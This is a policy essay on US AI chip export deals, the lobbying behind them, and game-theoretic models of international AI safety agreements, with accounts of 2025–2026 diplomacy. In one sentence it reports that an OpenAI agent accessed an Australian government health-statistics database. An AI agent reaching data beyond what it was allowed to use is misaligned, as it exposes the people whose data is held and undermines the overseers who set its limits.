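The Biden administration made the most systematic offer of chip access a week before it left office. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, and countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could not buy them. The roughly 120 countries in between each had a default limit of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, which a government could double by making an agreement with Washington.

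The rule offered more chips to those who accepted what the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised as "safety and security mitigations". These were mostly security measures. According to King & Spalding, another law firm, companies that wanted to build large data centres abroad had to meet strict security standards and quotas. The rule also required a licence to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold to require a safety plan, whereas the federal rule used it to prevent theft and did not address whether the model was dangerous in its owner's hands.

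Most of the rule's requirements were due to start on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, arguing that it burdened American companies and insulted friendly countries by putting them in a second tier. Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft had all criticised it. Their main argument was that countries that hit the limit would buy from Huawei, China's leading chip maker.

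President Trump visited the Gulf that same week and replaced the published tiers with deals negotiated country by country. The United Arab Emirates got American support for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI as its first large customer. The press reported a preliminary agreement for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, whereas the withdrawn rule would have allowed 50,000 over three years by default. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain also announced large orders.

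In return, the Emirates promised to finance American data centres at least as large as those at home and to bring their technology security rules closer to Washington's. The Saudis promised to invest $600 billion in the United States. The public terms covered keeping chips away from China but not testing models. American pressure over China had already worked on G42, the Emirati company behind the campus, which removed Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The chips came slowly, with the Commerce Department approving up to 35,000 advanced chips each for G42 and Humain in November 2025, subject to security and reporting requirements.

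Gulf governments had more to bargain with than most buyers because they could offer both energy and capital, and American developers short of both had reason to want the deal. Governments elsewhere have made similar plans. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced projects across six countries, including India, South Korea and Brazil. Announced projects are not always built, and Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that the war in Iran could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

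The third offer was open to most countries. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips and cloud services to models and applications, with help from federal loans and guarantees. The aim was to make other countries less dependent on Chinese technology. The order asked companies to explain how they would protect the systems from attack but did not make safety tests a condition of support.

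The programme competes with other countries' wish for independence. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes how Canada's government presents domestic compute as the way to stay competitive, while European projects try to keep data inside the EU. But Quartz reports that Indonesia's second-largest telecoms company needs Nvidia's chips and American cloud partners for its plan to multiply its AI servers by 25, at a cost of about $5 billion. For American negotiators, a foreign "sovereign" data centre full of American hardware is both a sale and a source of leverage.

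China has had the least stable terms. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier controls. By August it had agreed to let them resume in exchange for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Sellers had to show that American customers would not face shortages and send the chips for independent testing of their performance, but the policy did not require anyone to test an AI model.

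In late November 2026, about 600,000 H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report relayed by Crawford (2026) in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*. An H200 does about as much computation as an H100, so the stockpile is nearly as large as Epoch AI's median estimate of all the AI compute smuggled into China through 2025, which is 660,000 H100-equivalents.

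On November 16, 2026, the US government tightened its chip export rules again. Companies now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and data centres must check who ultimately owns their customers, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from training models on American chips rented in third countries, which was generally legal until then, according to Epoch AI's study of smuggling. The analyst Lennart Heim had pointed out this gap when the diffusion rule appeared, telling ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that a company can build a data centre anywhere and use it remotely.

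CyberScoop links the new rule to growing concern about AI's use in hacking and in designing biological weapons. If that link is right, safety influenced this rule more than the earlier deals, but only as a reason to deny access. Under the rule, a Malaysian data centre can't get better access by reporting dangerous training runs.

### Who gains at home

These terms arose partly because the government was bargaining on behalf of companies that wanted different things. Nvidia wanted to sell to China, where it earned $17 billion, 13% of its revenue, in the financial year that ended in January 2025. It wrote off $4.5 billion that spring after the government stopped H20 sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for years that export controls would only help Huawei.

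Huang resigned in November 2026, after reports of affairs with employees and with a Chinese business associate. Her company, Megaspeed, had reportedly arranged $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. The new export rule came days later. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited" and a sign of the scandal's influence. These could both be true if the scandal hastened a rule already in preparation. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reports that Huang's exit heightened concern about Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have since asked for records on whether officials mishandled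 an investigation into Megaspeed.

The US government also now has a direct financial interest in chip sales to China. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 25% of the revenue from 600,000 H200s would be $4.5 billion. Revenue on that scale gives an administration a reason to approve sales that its own export officials might refuse.

Cloud companies compete with Chinese buyers for the same chips. In late 2025 Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chip sellers serve American customers before exporting to China. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. One of its main sponsors, Senator Jim Banks, represents Indiana, where Amazon has its New Carlisle campus. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas proposed requiring location reporting for exported chips. Neither state has a leading chip designer that would lose revenue, so both senators' positions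 fit the simple prediction that politicians protect their states' economic gains. But both were hawkish on China long before they took an interest in chips.

Hawks and chip makers leave little room for a bargain over safety. A conditional offer of chips works only if the buyer believes that compliance will get it the chips and refusal won't. Hawks would deny China chips either way and Nvidia would sell them either way, so neither position gives China a reason to comply. Frontier developers that support strict controls are closer to the hawks, since the controls would help them even if China accepted safety rules. The general public would gain most from a conditional offer but has no lobby on chip licences.

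### What wears the leverage away

Buyers' alternatives to American AI are improving fastest in models. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without asking its developer, because the weights are public. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and they trail the best American models by months. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. This is partly because customers can get the Chinese models free or cheaply, which also makes them more attractive to a government weighing an American offer.

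Distillation helps these companies keep up. A developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at $15 per million, the collection would have cost about $480,000, compared with hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train a frontier model. Export controls cannot prevent distillation because only text crosses the border.

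Neither development removes the need for chips. A distilled model still needs compute to train and much more to serve millions of users, and a country that adopts a Chinese open-weight model will often run it on Nvidia hardware. Open models therefore weaken an American demand that other countries use American models with American safeguards much more than they weaken a demand attached to the chips. They also create a safety problem, because a user can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it.

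China's own chips look like a weaker substitute for foreign ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops of AI computing by 2030 and plans to invest $532 billion over five years (Hart 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). If the target uses the 16-bit measure common in Chinese statistics, it equals roughly 10 million H100s. Stanford HAI's latest count put the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and that stock has been more than tripling every year.

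On those numbers, Huawei can supply few third countries, so an American negotiator has little reason to worry about losing Indonesia to it soon. Hart reports, however, that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even where licences exist, and that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips. The think tank IFP had predicted that Beijing would create demand for domestic chips whatever the United States sold. Beijing apparently sees dependence on Nvidia as a disadvantage. In Nash's terms, the deal is therefore worth less than 100 even before a safety condition is added, so the condition would have to be less demanding for the deal to remain worthwhile.

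Buyers can also get around chip export controls by smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Trade statistics point to one route, through Malaysia. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. Mismatches in trade data can have innocent causes, such as one country recording where goods came from and the other where it believed they were going, but a $3 billion gap on one product is hard to explain this way.

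Finally, host governments gain power once the chips arrive. A government can inspect a data centre on its own soil, cut its electricity or seize it, regardless of the supplier's contract. The supplier keeps some power because chips become outdated quickly. If the world's compute keeps growing 3.3 times a year, a country that holds 1% of it and then loses access to new chips will have 0.3% after one year and less than 0.1% after two. The threat to stop deliveries therefore remains effective against a host that wants to keep up with the frontier, but matters much less to one that only wants to run today's models.

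The United States can also regulate chips it has already exported if American companies run them. Under international law a state may regulate conduct on its territory and by its own companies abroad, so both governments have authority over an American-run data centre in Abu Dhabi. Richardson and colleagues cite a proposal by Heim and others that operators keep records of large training runs, check developers' promises and enforce rules on governments' behalf. This would suit safety rules better than export licences do, because an operator can see roughly how much compute a customer is using, while a customs officer sees only the shipment. If the two governments disagreed, the operator would obey whichever could punish it more.

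## Negotiating safety rules between countries that gain unequally from AI

A country can suffer harm from frontier AI without having a frontier developer. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia can regulate AI products sold to Australians, but those rules would not cover a model that a company is still testing in California. Covering it would require cooperation from the United States, which would bear most of the cost of a strict rule.

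### Negotiators with a second audience at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a game on two levels. Governments bargain with each other, and each must also get the result accepted at home, by a legislature, ministries, interest groups or the public. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win this approval a country's "win-set". Two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap, and smaller win-sets make overlap less likely.

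The United States would need the votes of 67 senators to join a treaty on AI safety, but Amram counted only 42 who took catastrophic risk from AI seriously.

A small win-set can also help a negotiator. During the Panama Canal treaty negotiations, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. An American negotiator on AI could likewise cite the Senate to demand better terms, at the risk of getting no agreement.

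Putnam also distinguishes between governments that break a promise because they gain from breaking it and governments that break one because they cannot win the approval they need at home, which he calls "involuntary defection". Between 1985 and 1987, for example, the Germans doubted that President Reagan could cut the American budget deficit even if he sincerely promised to. A president who promised other countries that American developers would submit their models for testing would face similar doubts, since Congress has never passed a testing law and the next president could withdraw from an executive agreement.

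Domestic divisions can make a deal easier, too. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and the United States agreed to free its oil prices. Putnam found that each government contained a powerful minority that already wanted the policy other countries were demanding, and that foreign pressure helped those minorities win. The United States has such a minority on AI safety, including Scott Wiener and the senators behind the testing bill, but the president at Bonn was also willing to bargain.

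### Why countries join an agreement

Because no world government can make a country keep a treaty, the economist Scott Barrett studied treaties that hold together because no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he concluded that such treaties achieve little when many countries share a problem.

Suppose that ten identical countries could each restrain risky AI work. A country that did so would lose 8 units and reduce risk by an amount worth 3 units to each of the ten, including itself. No country would restrain its work alone, because it would lose 8 to gain 3. If all ten did it, each would gain 30 − 8 = 22.

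An agreement needs at least three members to benefit them, since each then gains 3 × 3 − 8 = 1. Three is also the only size that lasts. With four members, each gains 4, but a member that left while the others continued would gain 9. So three countries restrain themselves, the other seven gain 9 each without doing so, and the ten together gain 66 of a possible 220.

If restraint costs 26 instead of 8, an agreement needs nine members to be worth having (9 × 3 − 26 = 1). All nine stay, because if one left, the other eight would lose by continuing. Nearly every country joins, but the ten countries together gain only 36, and they would gain only 40 if all of them joined.

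A long list of signatories can therefore be misleading. About 150 countries signed the 1992 climate and biodiversity conventions, and a study published by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, examined whether those treaties achieved full cooperation or only recorded what each country would have done anyway. The ten countries in this example gain equally from restraint, so free riding can defeat an agreement even without inequality.

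### Paying the leader to accept a limit

Unequal gains from AI can also block a safety agreement that would benefit the countries as a group. Suppose one of ten countries leads in AI. A limit on AI development would deprive the leader of gains worth 50 and reduce its risk by an amount worth 20, so it would lose 30 overall. The other nine, which have no frontier developers, would gain 10 each. Together the ten would be better off by 90 − 30 = 60, but the leader would refuse unless the others paid it at least 30.

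If all ten split the gain of 60 equally, as in Nash's bargaining solution, the nine pay 4 each and the leader receives 36.

| | Limit without payment | Limit with a payment of 4 from each of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | −30 | +6 |
| Each of the other nine | +10 | +6 |
| All ten | +60 | +60 |

The nine countries have more than enough to pay, but each would rather the others paid. By Barrett's reasoning, only four would end up paying. Each would pay 7.5 of the necessary 30 and still gain 2.5. If a fifth joined them, each payer would gain 4, but the fifth could drop out and gain 10 instead, because the other four would still find it worthwhile to continue paying.

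Legislatures at home can also block the deal. If each of the nine would approve a payment of at most 3, they can raise only 27, and the win-sets no longer overlap. A payment also might not reach the people who lose. Most of the 50 is lost profits and wages at AI companies in a few places, while the payment goes to the national treasury. The companies would keep lobbying against the limit unless their legislature passed the money on.

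Countries such as Finland or Kenya could compensate the United States for slowing down with investment, energy, minerals or access to their markets rather than cash. A threat could also persuade the leader to slow down. If the nine could close their markets to the leader's AI companies, and this would cost the leader more than 30, it would accept the limit without compensation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used both methods. Members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and richer members later set up a fund to help poorer ones comply.

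### A rival that might cheat

The deal becomes more fragile if the leader has a rival with equally advanced AI. Suppose the rival faces the same cost of 50 and benefit of 20. If both comply, the nine gain 90 and pay 30 to each of the two countries, which leaves the nine with a total of 30.

But suppose that the rival takes part in the agreement and secretly carries on. The leader's benefit from reduced risk falls to 5, and it loses a further 15 in sales to the rival, so it loses 60 instead of 30. The nine gain 2.5 each instead of 10. If *p* is the chance that the rival complies, the leader will want a payment of at least

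30*p* + 60(1 − *p*) = 60 − 30*p*

The nine pay the rival 30 only if it complies, which they expect to cost 30*p*. After both payments they can expect to keep

90*p* + 22.5(1 − *p*) − (60 − 30*p*) − 30*p* = 67.5*p* − 37.5

This is positive only if *p* is above about 56%. If the nine think the rival is as likely to cheat as to comply, they will not pay, and the leader will not accept the limit without payment.

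Inspection could make the deal workable. If inspectors caught the rival breaking the rules early on, the leader could resume its work and return the payment, so nobody would lose much by trying. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can limit frontier development in ways that they can verify and independent auditors can check. If so, the chance of early detection would matter more to the leader than whether it trusted the rival.

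### What governments asked for in 2025 and 2026

Recent AI diplomacy roughly follows Barrett's pattern. The United States signed only the least demanding declaration.

| Occasion | What it asked for | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit in Paris, February 2025 | General principles for inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused to sign | Signed |
| UN vote on its scientific panel, February 2026 | Forty experts to assess the evidence on AI | Voted against | Voted for |
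| AI summit in New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary initiatives for trustworthy AI | Signed | Signed |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Compulsory testing, possibly an international institution | Not a signatory | Not a signatory |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Shared evaluation methods and incident reports | Not a signatory | Not a signatory |

About 60 countries signed the Paris AI summit's statement in 2025, but the United States and Britain declined. Vice President JD Vance warned there that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry. Britain said the text offered too little practical clarity on governance and did not deal properly with national security. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration that contained no binding commitments. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told that summit that his government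 rejected global governance of AI altogether.

The UN General Assembly set up the scientific panel on AI in 2025, along with a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. Neither can make binding rules, and the panel can only write reports. The United States and Paraguay still voted against the panel's proposed members, while 117 countries voted in favour. American officials objected to what the panel might lead to.

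At the General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. President Trump used his own speech there to dismiss any effort to build what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). In November, Guterres asked countries to complete the framework within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

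The day after Trump's speech, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for the kind of international measures he had rejected. Sam Altman wanted common international standards for measuring what models can do and how dangerous they are. Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that would let states check what frontier models can do (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Kratsios replied for the United States that fast progress was no reason to pause and that countries should write their own rules, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* (2026). Russia also wanted countries to make their own decisions about control, according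 to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting, but China was open to oversight within the UN (The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026)).

American companies and the American government have thus taken opposite positions on international rules, although the companies would bear most of the cost. The companies may support the rules because they want protection from less careful competitors, or because they expect the standards to cost them little. At home they accepted a lighter arrangement. After a White House meeting at the end of September, executives signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

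Two declarations that autumn show how the terms changed when companies joined. In September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Except perhaps for Canada and the United Arab Emirates, none of the 20 countries has a company near the frontier. The leaders called for compulsory testing before a model's release, independent evaluation, and work towards an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. They also wanted these measures not to widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

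The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries and ten companies signed it, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had also signed the September document, and the sixth country was France, the host. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI.

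Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft were among the companies that signed the Paris Call. The companies promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which is weaker than compulsory testing. Developers made a firmer commitment to mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, even during training, and governments firmly promised safe channels for whistleblowers. The declaration has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

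US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the US, Google and Meta did not sign. Google probably did not object to such promises in general, because it had accepted similar ones at the 2024 Seoul summit and the EU's voluntary code in 2025. Meta had refused the EU code, complaining of legal uncertainty.

Unequal gains cannot be the whole reason for the American position. In November 2023 the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries, including China, agreed to cooperate on risks from frontier AI. American companies led the field both then and in February 2025, when the United States refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. The main difference was the president. Ideology also outweighed local interests in the congressional votes on trade with China.

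### The European Union: a large market with few frontier developers

The simple prediction about districts, applied to countries, is that those with less to lose from AI rules will regulate more. The European Union is the best supporting example. It has about 450 million residents but only one well-known company that trains models near the frontier, Mistral in France. In 2024 it adopted the AI Act, the first broad AI law from a major economy.

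The act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, while the maximum in California is $1 million per violation.

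Member states with AI companies tried to soften these rules. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding obligations for the most general models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had Mistral to protect, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The final law kept the obligations.

Later changes to the act also fit the prediction. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit and medical devices, and in May 2026 the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 and August 2028. European banks, hospitals and manufacturers would have paid much of the cost of complying with these rules. The duties for frontier developers, most of which are American, stayed in place. The delay may have other explanations, since the technical standards for high-risk systems were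 late and European politicians were worried about slow growth in general.

A country with little AI industry to lose will not necessarily regulate AI. Neither Canada nor Australia has much of a frontier industry, but Canada's AI bill lapsed when its parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and Australia decided in December 2025 to rely mostly on existing laws. Both are small markets, so a company could respond to strict rules by releasing its models there late or not at all. The EU, like California and New York, has too many customers for a developer to abandon. But unlike an American state, the EU has to negotiate with Washington, and in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Access to the American market thus gives the United States leverage over the EU.

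### Sharing AI's benefits as a side payment

In the example, countries without frontier AI pay the leader to accept a limit. Most proposals for sharing AI's benefits would instead have the leader compensate other countries for accepting safety rules, such as not hosting developers that want to avoid regulation. This cannot persuade a reluctant leader to limit itself, because it raises the leader's costs. If the leader also gave the other nine countries 2 each, it would need 48 from the deal instead of 30. Benefit sharing is more useful when the leader already wants rules and needs other countries to comply.

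Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies share AI's benefits, such as access to compute, with countries that adopt safety rules and help prevent dangerous AI development elsewhere. The proposal is modeled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and were promised help with nuclear energy. The 2025 US chip deals with Gulf countries show that such offers can attract partners, though the United States used them to get investment and keep chips from China.

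Another proposal, from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020), is that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. In its illustrative schedule, a company gives nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output and 1% on the next slice. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so a company earning $200 billion a year would give 1% of $80 billion, or $800 million, about ten cents for each person in the world. The rates rise steeply at higher profits, so the pledge would raise large sums only if AI companies become far more profitable than any company today.

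Countries could also build advanced AI together in a shared laboratory similar to CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Members would own part of the results, so they would not have to rely on another government's promise to share them. But the leading country would have to contribute its best technology, and it has the most to gain from working alone.

All three ideas could spread the dangers they are meant to control. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A country that receives chips could train a dangerous model, and a country that receives a model's weights could remove its safeguards. Providing access to models over the internet, or to compute in inspected data centres, would lower that risk, but it would also leave recipients dependent on a supplier that can cut them off. Emmanuel Macron argues that every region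 should develop its own computing power and models to avoid such dependence.

Promises to share future gains are also hard to believe, because a country or company that became rich and powerful enough to owe the money might be too powerful for anyone to make it pay. American policy can change quickly too. The Trump administration withdrew the Biden administration's offer of chips after four months.

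Legislators may refuse to fund payments to other countries. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $8 billion of foreign aid that it had already approved. Chueri and Törnberg found that legislators rarely propose compensating even their own countries' workers who lose out to AI. A senator whose voters fear for their jobs would have trouble explaining why people abroad should get a share of AI's profits. Access to compute may be easier to approve, since American companies sell it and the cost does not appear in the aid budget.

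### Whether rivalry matters more than unequal gains

Another view is that the United States and China distrust each other too much to limit AI, however the gains are divided. American leaders mostly give this kind of reason. Trump promised the UN General Assembly that the United States would keep racing to be AI's undisputed leader (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). In November 2026, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply chains from risks involving China (EconoTimes, 2026, *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, citing the Financial Times). The American government will make AI agreements with other countries when the purpose is to compete with China.

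If two countries cared only about being ahead of each other, side payments would be useless, because any gain for one would be a loss for the other. But a limit that applied equally to both, and that both could verify, would leave their relative positions unchanged, so neither would lose by it. In the earlier example, much of the leader's loss came from the rival's cheating. If countries do think this way, governments should fund inspection before benefit sharing.

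China's behaviour fits both explanations. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position. A country that is behind would gain from limits that slowed the country ahead, so unequal gains could explain China's greater openness to oversight. But the trailing country also has the most reason to cheat, and American officials who suspect China of wanting limits in order to slow the United States would be reacting to both rivalry and unequal gains.

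The two governments reached a narrow deal on AI incidents around the time of the General Assembly, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The deal shows that rivalry does not prevent every agreement, but it is weak evidence about whether the two would accept a limit on development, because sharing information about accidents requires little sacrifice and gives neither side a lead. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would be somewhat harder to agree on. Neither country would lose much business, but each would have to decide how far to let the other check its models.
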